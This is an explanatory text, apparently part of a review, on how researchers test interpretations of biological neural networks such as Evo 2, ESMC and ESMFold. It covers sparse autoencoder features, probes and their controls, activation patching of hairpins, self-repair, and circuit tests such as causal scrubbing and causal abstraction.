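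The dictionary is public as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, so other researchers can check its labels. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the feature detects prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. On 80 genomes with 386 known prophages, the feature fired cleanly in the prophage regions of some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. With nearby signals grouped, it reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations reached 0.680, and the best conventional tool about 0.79. The single feature came remarkably close to the trained classifier, but anyone who reads "prophage" as its meaning would misinterpret it in some of the genomes.

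ESMC, a protein language model with 6 billion weights, has a catalogue of features produced by an autoencoder. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the autoencoder rewrites 2,560 activations in layer 60 as 16,384 features, exactly 64 of which are active for each amino acid. The language model GPT-5 wrote a description of every feature, including 3,096 structural motifs, 2,984 ligand-binding sites and 1,189 catalytic functions.

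Hu, Cheng and colleagues used the features to sort 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 classes. A logistic regression given only a list of the most active features in each protein was right 78.9% of the time. Adding the strength of each feature raised its accuracy to 85.6%. BLASTp, a standard search for similar sequences, reached 80.5%, and a regression on three-letter fragments of the sequence reached 57.3%. The features contain useful information about enzymes. But ESMC does not output enzyme classes, so a list of the features that matter most to the regression explains the regression rather than ESMC. The comparison also lacks a regression on ESMC's raw activations, which would show whether rewriting them as features helped.

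The individual labels also explain only a little of the regression. Hydrolases are enzymes that use water to break chemical bonds, and the description of the most informative feature for them closely matches the textbook arrangement of their active site. But the feature's mutual information with enzyme class is only 0.025, so knowing whether it is active removes less than 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. The regression's accuracy comes from many features together, and how it works is harder to describe than this one recognisable feature suggests.

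### A map of the tree of life

Some information is spread across activations in ways that a list of separate features describes poorly. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) looks for one possible example, the evolutionary relationships between more than 2,400 species of bacteria. A reference database supplied the distances between species, based on mutations in 120 genes. The researchers sampled random 4,000-letter stretches covering about 5% of each genome rather than comparing the same genes across species, because similar genes would have produced similar activations whatever Evo 2 had learned. They averaged the layer 24 activations over the second half of each stretch to get one point per species.

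They then linked each point to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two species along the shortest path through the links. These path lengths rose steadily with evolutionary distance, except at the largest distances, nearly all of which involved one unusual order of bacteria. The researchers also trained a linear transformation to find a 10-dimensional part of the activations where similarity between points reflects evolutionary distance. The correlation between predicted and actual distances was 0.98, and these 10 dimensions contained about 70% of the variation among the points. When the researchers left whole branches of the tree out of training, the correlation for those branches was about 0.9, so the map extends to bacteria it was not fitted to, although less accurately.

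It is less clear what the map represents. Related bacteria have DNA with similar statistics, such as the proportion of G and C letters and the preferred three-letter codes for each amino acid. Goodfire found that counts of combinations of up to four letters across a genome predict a species' position in the 10 dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2 may therefore mainly track these statistics, and the map may resemble the tree of life because related species share them. To find out how much Evo 2's training contributes, one could fit the same kind of map to the letter counts alone and to the activations of an untrained copy of the model. Goodfire reports neither comparison. It suggests that Evo 2 infers the species to improve its predictions, but leaves how the model builds and uses the map to later work.

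### Controls for catalogues, maps and probes

Untrained networks are an important control because some information survives any processing, and without them a team can mistake patterns in the data for something its model has learned. Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the resulting activations. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, which strongly supports the claim that the original matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. But hundreds of the new features fired on particular types of amino acid, so a catalogue entry such as "fires on glycine" is not evidence of learning. In language models, researchers found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable-looking features even from randomly initialised transformers.

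Probes need the same comparison. Lindsey and colleagues trained probes to tell viral from bacterial DNA using the activations of several genome models, then repeated the test with random weights. For one model, Nucleotide Transformer v2, the correlation coefficient fell from 0.951 to 0.583. Training clearly mattered, but a probe on the untrained network still did much better than chance. They also shuffled the letters of each test sequence, which keeps the letter proportions but destroys the order. The scores dropped to between 0 and 0.13, so letter proportions explained little of the models' success.

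A *control task* tests whether a probe succeeds because it has learned the task itself. The experimenter replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, for example by randomly assigning each type of amino acid to "helix" or "not helix", and trains the probe again. If the probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that the model represents helices. Powerful probes are more likely than simple ones to learn arbitrary labels. In Lindsey and colleagues' tests, a small neural network did only slightly better than a linear probe, which suggests that the information was easy to read from the activations.

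Matches can also arise because both the feature and the concept are common. Suppose a feature fires at random on 5% of amino acids, and a typical domain is 200 amino acids long. The chance that the feature misses a given domain is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so its domain-level recall is almost 1. Its precision equals the share of all amino acids that have the annotation. If that share is 40%, the F1 score is 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4 = 0.57, and a meaningless feature passes the 0.5 threshold. Researchers can rule out such matches by comparing each feature with random ones that fire equally often. The lack of matches in the shuffled ESM-2 suggests that Simon and Zou's concepts were rare enough to avoid this problem.

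Biologists recognise cell types by marker genes, which are often highly expressed, so a method for interpreting cell models could pick them out by expression alone. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) scored how much each gene contributed to a prediction of cell type. These scores picked out marker genes far better than a simple ranking by expression did. In one family of models, which receives genes in order of expression, the highest scores were concentrated among the earliest genes. The researchers could not determine from this pattern whether those genes were informative or whether the models simply favoured early positions.

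Annotation databases also introduce bias, because they cover well-studied proteins and organisms best. An apparent false match may therefore reflect a gap in the database. Simon and Zou found that a feature for the Nudix box, a short motif in certain enzymes, fired on a protein for which Swiss-Prot listed no such motif. Another database, InterPro, confirmed that the motif was there. But database gaps don't explain every apparent false match. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that at least two genome models had flagged as viral and that their reference data did not list. They judged 22 to be likely viruses and 92 possible ones. Most of the rest showed only weak signs of a virus or were other kinds of mobile DNA.

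The same bias can leave the most important features unlabelled. Migliorini and colleagues predicted Boltz-2's binding strengths from 291 of the 16,384 PairSAE features, and the predictions accounted for about 53% of the variation on a separate test set. Most of the ten most influential features at each layer fired on ligands, for which few annotations exist. One feature associated with weak predicted binding fired in examples where Boltz-2 had placed the ligand away from the protein. It may detect failed placements rather than a chemical property, and labels from protein databases would not show this.

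A catalogue also omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers often measure this by running the model on the reconstructed activations and calculating

loss recovered = 1 − (L_reconstructed − L_original) / (L_zeroed − L_original)

Here each L is the model's prediction error, and L_zeroed is the error when every activation in the layer is set to zero. Simon and Zou's autoencoders recovered between 98.4% and 100%. High scores are easy to get on this measure because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage. If the original error were 2.0 and the zeroed error 7.0, a score of 98.4% would mean an error of 2.08. The extra 0.08 could come from losing an entire ability that the model needs for only a few proteins. In their steering experiments, Simon and Zou added the reconstruction error back to the activations, so the model continued to use information that no feature describes.

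PairSAE reconstructs the activations for a pair by adding a contribution from the first position, a contribution from the second and a constant, so the reconstructions for pairs (1,2) and (3,4) always have the same sum as those for (1,4) and (3,2). It therefore cannot fully represent which positions touch when 1 touches 2 and 3 touches 4 but the other pairs are far apart. Migliorini and colleagues report how well the features match annotations, but not how much of the pair activations the features fail to reconstruct.

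A fluent description is weak evidence that a feature has a clear meaning, because language models can find a plausible biological name for almost any list of genes or proteins. A description should at least predict where else the feature fires. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions of 1,200 features, then use them to predict how strongly each feature would fire in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. The test used only the highest value in each protein, so a description could score well by identifying the right protein family even if it got the amino acids wrong. Repeating the procedure with the feature values shuffled among the proteins would be a useful control. Claude would probably still write convincing descriptions, but they should not predict the shuffled values.

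### Useful without being explanations

Like AlphaFold's structures, features can be useful to biologists who do not know how the network computed them. The Nudix feature, for example, exposed a gap in Swiss-Prot. Another of Simon and Zou's features suggests binding sites in enzymes that attach sugars, though these still need checking. Hu, Cheng and colleagues' regression is also useful where BLASTp fails. For the 123 test enzymes with no similar sequence in the training data, the correct class was among its top five predictions 62.1% of the time.

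*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) likewise presents features of protein models as a way to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looks for features associated with heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features fired on disulfide bonds and other known causes of stability, while others pointed to amino acids that no one had previously linked to it. An experimenter can mutate those amino acids and measure the nanobody's melting temperature.

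Catalogues are just as useful to researchers who want to explain the network, because they narrow the search for its internal variables. A team working on the hairpin question could look in ESMFold's middle blocks for features that activate at the turn between the two strands. The team could then test whether the predicted hairpin depends on any features that pass the controls.

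## Testing whether the model uses a variable, and for what

To test whether a model uses a variable revealed by a probe or feature, and for what, researchers need a specific hypothesis about the variable's role. From that hypothesis, they predict how changing the variable inside the network will affect the output. They then make the change and compare the new output with the prediction.

### Four criteria for a variable in use

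In 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues made an early attempt to set out what this evidence should include. They write a network's computation as Y = g(X, I), where X is the input, Y is the output and g is the method. I is an *intermediate*, a quantity that the method needs but that is neither an input nor an output. For the method y = wx, the intermediate is w. They propose four criteria for deciding that a network uses g:

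1. The network's activations encode I, so a probe can read it.
2. Networks that encode I better also make better predictions.
3. I explains almost all the variation in some part of the activations.
4. Changing I to a new value I′ inside the network changes the output from g(X, I) to g(X, I′).

The first two criteria are correlational. Kantamneni and colleagues call the third weak causal evidence, because it would be odd for a network to devote part of its activations to a quantity it never uses. But the third criterion is still observational, and a quantity that is only a by-product of the network's computation could meet it. Only the fourth involves an intervention.

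They developed the criteria on the task y = wx, using 25 transformers with different numbers of layers and activations. Larger transformers usually encoded w, but many smaller ones did not. For the fourth criterion, they fitted a linear map from w and w² to the activations, used it to calculate the activations for w = 0.5, and inserted them into the networks. The outputs then matched w = 0.5 in 4 of the 25 networks. The intervention partly worked in 5 others and failed in 16. Some networks had encoded w², and their outputs matched both 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same square.

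The 16 failures are hard to interpret because those networks may not use w, or may use it in a form the linear map could not reproduce. Kantamneni and colleagues state the third and fourth criteria as "if and only if" conditions, which would make every failure count against the method. That is too strict, because a failure could also come from a badly designed intervention.

### Which method the spring networks use

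For the spring, Kantamneni and colleagues compared three numerical methods, each of which computes a different intermediate quantity. As before, A is the matrix that contains the spring's frequency and damping, and Δt is the time step. The scores in the table are for undamped springs.

| | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it finds the next state | Combines several earlier states and their rates of change | Applies the first few terms of the series for e^(AΔt) to the present state | Multiplies the present state by e^(AΔt) |
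| Intermediate tested | AΔt | (AΔt)³ | e^(AΔt) |
| 1. Best probe score (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 2. Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 3. Largest share of variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 4. Share of networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The matrix exponential, e^(AΔt), scored highest on every criterion. To test the fourth, the researchers replaced part of each network's activations with values generated from the intermediate alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still made better predictions than a baseline that always guesses the average. This is a low standard, but the matrix exponential also outperformed the alternatives by about a factor of ten. In a second version, the researchers changed Δt or the spring's frequency, recalculated the intermediate and checked whether the network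 now made predictions for the altered spring. This tests the criterion more directly, and the matrix exponential again worked best.

The other two methods also had fairly high scores, but the networks may not use all three. Since e^(AΔt) is the sum of a series in powers of AΔt, a network that stores it may make those powers readable as well. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this simpler explanation by generating artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone and scoring the other two intermediates on them. The results for the first and third criteria were close to those from the real networks, so the evidence for the other two methods could be a by-product of storing e^(AΔt). Researchers in other studies could also simulate the mechanism they propose to see which unused variables a probe would find in it.

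The result also makes sense given the training data, because the time steps were as long as a full oscillation and the two rival methods are accurate only for short steps. But the study compared only three methods. An undamped spring also obeys the exact rule xₙ₊₁ = 2cos(ω₀Δt)xₙ − xₙ₋₁, and cos(ω₀Δt) is an entry of e^(AΔt), so a network that used this rule might pass many of the same tests. The study also doesn't describe how the networks calculate e^(AΔt) from the earlier points or how they carry out the multiplication, so its account is a mechanism sketch that includes a well-tested variable.

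The evidence was much weaker for damped springs. The matrix exponential's scores on the first three criteria fell to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.16, hardly better than those of the multistep method. Together, all three intermediates explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that these networks may use a method outside their list, and that a network needs less precision when the motion is dying away.

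### Transplanting a hairpin

No one has a short list of methods that a protein predictor might use, so *Two Stages of Folding* first finds where in the network the choice between a hairpin and a helix happens, then tests which variables matter there. It covers ESMFold, OpenFold (a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2) and Boltz-1, whose design resembles AlphaFold 3.

The middle part of each model, its *trunk*, has two sets of activations. The sequence representation has a list of numbers for every amino acid, and the pairwise representation has a list for every pair of amino acids. In ESMFold, each of the trunk's 48 blocks updates both representations and passes information from each to the other. A structure module then turns the result into coordinates.

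In a typical experiment, the researchers ran the model on a "donor" protein with a hairpin and a "target" protein with two helices joined by a turn. They replaced the target's activations in a region of 15 to 20 amino acids with those from the donor's hairpin, and checked whether the predicted structure had a hairpin there. They also did the reverse, with helices as donors. With 200 targets and several donors for each motif, this came to about 10,000 experiments.

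When the researchers replaced both representations in all 48 blocks, the donor's motif appeared in about 40% of cases, or roughly 4,000. They used only these successful pairs in the next test, where they replaced one representation in one block. Replacing the sequence representation at the first block worked in about 40% of the 4,000, which is about 1,600 cases, or 16% of the original 10,000. "Patching worked 40% of the time" could therefore describe either test. The success rate for the sequence representation fell sharply after the first eight blocks. Replacing the pairwise representation had little effect in the early blocks, began to work around block 25 and was most effective near block 35.

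The researchers explain this pattern as information moving from the sequence representation to the pairwise one. They tested this on 400 ESMFold cases in which the patch at the first block had worked. Within about ten blocks, the target's pairwise representation had become much more like the donor's, but not when they blocked the path from sequence to pairs in those blocks. Disabling the same path for 15 consecutive blocks almost eliminated the hairpins if the disabled blocks began early, but had no effect if they began after block 12. Disabling the path in the opposite direction made little difference, so the loss of hairpins did not come from general damage to the model.

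Boltz-1 provides a further check because its sequence-to-pair path exists only in the first four blocks. Its critical period ended at block 4. That the timing matches each model's design is some of the study's best evidence for how the parts work together.

### Charge early, distance late

The patching experiments show when information moves but not what it represents. In the early blocks, the researchers tested electric charge, because opposite charges on the two strands often help stabilise real hairpins. They subtracted the average activations of negatively charged amino acids from those of positively charged ones to get a "charge direction". They added this direction to one helix and subtracted it from the other in about 500 cases per model. Hairpins formed in all three models, mostly when the researchers made this change in early blocks.

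A strong push in any direction might disrupt a helix, so the researchers also tested whether the effect depended on the sign of the charge. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge in ESMFold moved them about 10 Å (ångströms) further apart on average, while giving two helices opposite charges brought them closer together. In small proteins of up to 40 amino acids, the distance changed smoothly as the steering became stronger. One would expect these results if the models treat the direction as charge, and they are hard to explain as general disruption.

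In the late blocks, the variable was the distance between two amino acids, which a linear probe on the pairwise representation predicted with an R² of about 0.9. The researchers used the probe's direction to steer pairs on opposite strands towards 5.5 Å, a typical separation in a hairpin. The strands moved together and hairpins formed, most often when the researchers steered in the middle to late blocks.

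They also tested what the structure module does with this information. They multiplied the whole pairwise representation by factors from 0 to 2 just before it entered the module. Larger factors expanded the predicted structure and smaller ones shrank it. For ESMFold, the average distance changed by about 15 Å in total. Scaling the sequence representation had almost no effect. The structure module therefore seems to use the pairwise representation as a source of distances. This experiment is more informative than the probe about the variable's role, because it shows which part of the model uses the variable and how that affects the output.

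Finally, the researchers transferred pairwise activations between models. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, without using any information about folding, and used it to patch hairpins from OpenFold and Boltz-1 into ESMFold. At the best block, patches from ESMFold itself worked in about 22% of cases, compared with 15% for OpenFold and 10% for Boltz-1. The translated patches worked only in ESMFold's late blocks, as had the patches from ESMFold itself. The three models appear to represent some of the same geometry in similar ways, although they could still calculate it differently.

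### What the folding experiments leave unexplained

The full patch failed in about 6,000 of the 10,000 experiments, and the two-stage account does not explain why. All the single-block results come from the pairs that succeeded. If the targets in those pairs were already close to forming the other motif, for example, the two stages might describe only an easy subset of proteins. Comparing the successful and failed pairs would be a good next step.

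The definition of a hairpin was also generous, requiring only two strands of at least two amino acids each, with a loop of up to five between them. The models assigned low confidence to the patched structures, some of which had overlapping atoms or breaks in the chain. A program that designs sequences for a given structure could not find any that would fold into these patched structures.

Both motifs are local, covering 12 to 25 amino acids. We don't yet know how the trunk arranges distant parts of a protein into an overall shape, and *Two Stages of Folding* suggests that long-range contacts might need different mechanisms.

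The account also omits recycling. ESMFold normally feeds its results back through the trunk several times, but the researchers switched this off because it changes little for short proteins. In their own test, that was true for proteins with fewer than 100 amino acids, but predictions for longer ones kept changing substantially. The patching targets had between 100 and 400 amino acids, so an account based on a single pass may miss part of how ESMFold normally reaches its answer.

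The study gives evidence that charge matters in the early stage and distance matters in the late stage. The largest gap is that it does not show how the trunk calculates distances from charges and other properties of the sequence.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, looked for some of the intervening steps. They trained sparse autoencoders on both representations at five blocks of ESMFold's trunk, and first measured what the trunk adds to the language model that feeds it. A probe on the language model's final activations scored 0.636 at predicting whether two amino acids touch, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the trunk's features raised the score to 0.954. For properties of single amino acids, such as whether they belong to an active site, the gain was at most 0.014.

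These results suggest that the trunk computes much of the geometry itself, rather than only passing on information from the language model. However, the size of the gain depends on the probe. Attention in protein language models often links amino acids that are in contact, so the language model may contain contact information in a form that this probe could not detect.

Liu and colleagues then estimated how much each feature contributes to features in later blocks. They tested these links by removing an earlier feature, measuring the change in the later one, and comparing it with the effect of an artificial change of the same size. In the sequence representation, removing the real feature had 56.6 times the effect of the artificial change. But most changes of that size would be in directions the later feature doesn't respond to. When the artificial change also matched the real one in this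 respect, the ratio fell to 1.42, and removing the real feature had the larger effect in only 62% of cases. For the pairwise representation, the ratio fell from 31.7 to 1.64. The stricter comparison still supports the links on average, but the weaker one greatly exaggerated them.

About 73% of the links agreed with known biochemistry, as judged by a set of keyword rules. The rules are so broad that a link from a leucine feature to a geometric one counts as supported if the second label contains any of several terms, including "helix", "core" and "long-range". Many randomly chosen pairs of features would probably pass too, and their pass rate would show how impressive 73% is.

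### When removing a part changes little

Liu and colleagues also found that the predicted fold stayed consistent when they removed any single feature, and concluded that many features together influence the output. This is plausible, but removing a feature can also have little effect because later parts of the network compensate for the loss, which is called *self-repair*.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing an attention layer from a language model made a later attention layer contribute more to the output and some MLP layers reduce it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost effect. An ablation score based on the final output would therefore greatly underestimate the removed layer's contribution. The compensation can also be spread across many neurons. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that, in one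 case, the 1,000 neurons that changed most accounted for only about half of the total change in the final MLP layer.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the parts of a model that compensate during self-repair were already active. The name self-repair wrongly suggests that a backup switches on when something breaks. Suppose component A adds 10 points to an answer's score and component B always subtracts 40% of whatever A adds, so the total is 6. If an experimenter removes A, B's contribution changes from −4 to 0, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. B appears to respond to the damage, but it follows the same rule as before.

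They tested this idea in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured the contribution E of later parts of the network. If a part always responds in proportion to the signal, its contribution should follow a straight line,

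E(λ) = a + γλ

where a is the part's own contribution and γ is the strength of its response. A backup would instead stay flat until the signal became weak enough to trigger it. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the original signal. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses well, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range.

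This is good evidence against a hidden switch in these cases. It does not show that all self-repair works the same way, because the researchers chose parts associated with words for truth and falsehood and mainly studied one task. They also point out that common kinds of ablation correspond to different doses. Setting a neuron to zero, setting it to its average and copying its value from another input can therefore give different estimates of its importance. In the example with A and B, 10 correctly measures A's direct contribution, and 6 correctly measures what the whole network loses without A.

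A small effect from removing one feature in ESMFold is therefore weak evidence that the trunk does not use it. Removing related features together and measuring how later features change would be more informative.

### Activations that never occur in normal use

An intervention with a large effect can also mislead, because a patch can easily create activations that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network has two activations, and all its natural states lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. Combining the first activation from the state (r, 0) with the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 × r from the origin and therefore outside the circle, even though each activation is normal on its own. They also found that several common methods,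 including reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, produce unnatural states in real networks.

These states can be harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the layer's output doesn't change. But an unnatural state may activate a pathway that normally has no effect on the output. If this pathway happens to produce the expected output, the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

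This problem may affect the patched proteins, since low confidence and overlapping atoms are both signs of unusual states. The researchers also gave ESMFold the donor's amino acids in place of the target's own, and this produced hairpins less often than patching the whole trunk did. They conclude that the trunk's activations contain information beyond the raw sequence. Another possibility is that the patches hold the trunk in a combination of states that no real sequence would produce.

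In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied how often interventions succeed for the wrong reason. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. By switching the pathways off, they could tell exactly which interventions depended on them.

Rejecting interventions that moved the activations too far from their natural range did not rule out the misleading successes. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures placed the misleading successes closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Limiting later neurons to their natural ranges and checking whether the effect disappeared worked much better, but this test often failed when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual.

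Methods that search for the most effective direction were especially vulnerable to the planted pathways. In the pronoun task, when these pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successes from one such method relied mainly on a planted pathway. Optimisation favours whatever changes the output, and a hidden pathway can be easier to exploit than the real mechanism.

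Liu and Chen's results for unmodified models are more encouraging. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of the successes depended on neurons outside their natural range. But in the models with planted pathways, the same test caught no more than 2.6% of the cases that involved unusual combinations. It flagged about 30% of successes in Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers excluded the most obvious direction from the search in a grammar task. So ordinary patching may be fairly safe, but a direction found by optimisation isn't necessarily part of the normal mechanism.

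### Control and normal operation

The strength of an intervention matters for the same reason. *Two Stages of Folding* steered charge by three standard deviations and distance by 20. In the small proteins, charge steering began to have an effect at about 0.4. Steering by 20 standard deviations can show that a direction controls the structure, but the direction may have a much smaller effect at normal values.

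Other evidence makes it likely that the models normally use distance. The probe works on unaltered activations, and modest changes in the scale of the pairwise representation change the structure's size. Even without any intervention, the connections from the pairwise representation to the sequence representation in all three models direct attention towards amino acids that are close together.

The case for charge is less complete. In real hairpins, hydrogen bonds between the strands' backbones provide most of the stability, and attraction between charges only adds to it. ESMFold may predict many hairpins from other features, such as amino acids that favour a tight turn. The steering experiments show that its predictions respond to charge, but not how often charge determines whether it predicts a hairpin.

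A direct test would start with hairpins that ESMFold predicts from ordinary sequences. Researchers could set the charge signal on both strands to its average, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many hairpins disappear. If 90% remained, the model would seldom depend on charge, even though changing the charge signal can control the prediction. Other clues might make up for the missing charge, so researchers would also need to remove the signals for turns and water-repelling amino acids, first separately and then together with charge.

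## Testing a whole proposed mechanism

Removing ESMFold's charge signal, alone or with a few others, would show how much the network depends on it. To test an account of a complete mechanism, researchers also keep the parts included in the account, disable everything else and check whether the behaviour remains.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out three tests for a circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". They proposed that 26 of the heads produce this behaviour.

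All three tests rely on one measurement. Let M be the set of all the network's parts and S any selection from them. F(S) is the average score on the task when the parts in S run normally and every other part gives a fixed average output. For GPT-2, the score was how strongly the model preferred "Mary" to "John". S∖K means the parts in S except those in K. A circuit C then has to meet these conditions:

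- *Faithfulness:* |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit alone does about as well as the whole network.
- *Completeness:* |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K within C, so the circuit and the network respond alike when they lose the same parts.
- *Minimality:* for every part v in C, there is some K within the rest of C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so every part matters in at least one situation.

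A toy network shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose it has two parts, A and B, and either can do the task alone. It scores 1 if at least one of them is running and 0 if neither is. Someone who finds A but overlooks B will propose the circuit {A}.

| Test | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Circuit 1, network 1: passes | Circuit 1, network 1: passes |
| Completeness, with A removed from both | Circuit 0, network 1: fails | Circuit 1, network 1: passes |
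| Minimality of A | Score falls from 1 to 0 without A: passes | With B already removed, score falls from 1 to 0 without A: passes |

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, but when the experimenter removes A, the circuit stops working while the network keeps working. {A, B} passes every test. It passes the minimality test only because the experimenter can choose K, since removing A has no effect while B is still running. If the network also had a useless part D, the circuit {A, B, D} would be faithful and complete but not minimal.

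GPT-2 small had a similar arrangement. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that normally copy the name into the answer, other heads contributed more. A smaller circuit without these other heads was also faithful but failed the completeness test. The 26-head circuit scored 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. However, a search for the worst choices of K found some for which the circuit and the model behaved quite differently, which the researchers took as a sign of gaps in their understanding.

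They had to search because a circuit of 26 parts has about 67 million subsets. Later studies often use a cheaper test that removes the whole circuit at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the two scores as

faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

completeness = [F(M∖C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

where F(∅) is the score with every part replaced by its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it should be able to do the task.

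The test that takes less computation catches the error in the toy network, where B still scores 1 after A is removed. But it misses other backups. Suppose a network needs A together with either B or D. The circuit {A, B} gets perfect scores on both measures, since D alone can't do the task. But removing only B makes the circuit fail while the full network continues with A and D, so Wang and colleagues' version of the test would reveal that the circuit is missing D.

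### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can pass all of these tests and still be only a list of parts. To explain the behaviour, researchers also have to say what each part computes and test that claim. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to do this in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). If a part represents only one property of the input, then swapping its activations for those from another input with the same property should make no difference to the behaviour.

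Imagine a protein model that predicts a hairpin when the two strands have opposite charges and there is a tight turn between them. The hypothesis is that component P represents whether the charges are opposite, Q represents whether there is a turn, a final component combines the two, and nothing else matters. The test goes as follows:

1. Choose a reference protein, for example one with opposite charges but no turn.
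2. Run the network on another protein with opposite charges, chosen at random, and keep P's activations.
3. Run it on a third protein, one without a turn, and keep Q's activations.
4. Take the activations of every supposedly irrelevant component from further random proteins.
5. Combine all of these in a single run and record the prediction.
6. Repeat this for many reference proteins and compare the average error with the original network's.

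If the hypothesis also describes how P computes the charges from earlier components, the experimenter makes the same kind of swap among those components, and so on back to the input. Suppose Q also represents the length of the strands, and the network uses that information. The swaps in step 3 then mix up the lengths, so the error rises and the hypothesis fails.

A good score is easier to get with a vague hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis could treat the entire network as one component that computes the prediction from the whole protein. It would permit no swaps that could raise the error, but it would explain nothing. A good score therefore means little unless we know how much the hypothesis allowed the experimenter to scramble. Averages can also hide mistakes that cancel out. If the original and the scrubbed network are each right about 80% of proteins, they may agree on as few as 60%,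 because their errors can fall on different proteins.

### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. *Causal abstraction* is a relation between a network and a simpler algorithm, and researchers test it with swaps that should change the output in a particular way. Geiger, Lu and colleagues developed this approach for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

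Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that it first computes V = a + b, which it represents in a set of activations Z, and then adds c. To test this, the researcher picks a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, V is 9 for the source input. Setting V to 9 while the algorithm processes the base input changes its output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on the base input, replaces Z with its values from the source run, and checks whether the network also outputs 12. This use of activation patching is called an *interchange intervention*.

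*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs match:

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[N(bᵢ; Z ← Z(sᵢ)) = H(bᵢ; V ← V(sᵢ))]

N is the network, H is the algorithm, and bᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source inputs of pair i. The arrow means "set to", and 1[…] is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. Strict causal abstraction requires a perfect match for every permitted intervention, including those on several variables at once. The accuracy measures how close the network comes to this on the tested pairs. Kantamneni and colleagues' fourth criterion for the spring networks is a similar test for one variable, in which the experimenter changes an intermediate and predicts the new output.

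The accuracy can be high even when the patched activations are irrelevant, because many patches should leave the prediction unchanged. In the imaginary hairpin model, suppose that half the proteins have opposite charges, half have a turn, and the two properties are independent. Changing the charge variable should affect the prediction only if the base and source differ in that variable and the base has a turn, which is true of a quarter of the pairs. An experimenter who patched irrelevant activations would change no predictions and still score 75%. Scoring only the pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change solves this problem.

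An interchange intervention also leaves the rest of the network running normally, so a perfect score for V doesn't show how the network calculates V or whether the algorithm omits something else that matters. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test for omissions, because it randomises everything that should be irrelevant if the hypothesis is right. The interchange score also depends on how the researcher chose Z, since theorists have proved that, with no limits on the mapping, one can match a network to almost any algorithm.

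### The fraction of performance recovered

Many studies summarize the result as a single percentage, the *fraction of performance recovered*. It measures how much of the increase in error caused by ablation the explanation reverses. It extends the loss-recovered score for sparse autoencoders to any explanation that can replace the original parts. If the error is 2.0 for the intact model, 6.0 after ablation and 2.2 with the explanation, the fraction is (6.0 − 2.2) / (6.0 − 2.0) = 3.8 / 4.0, or 95%.

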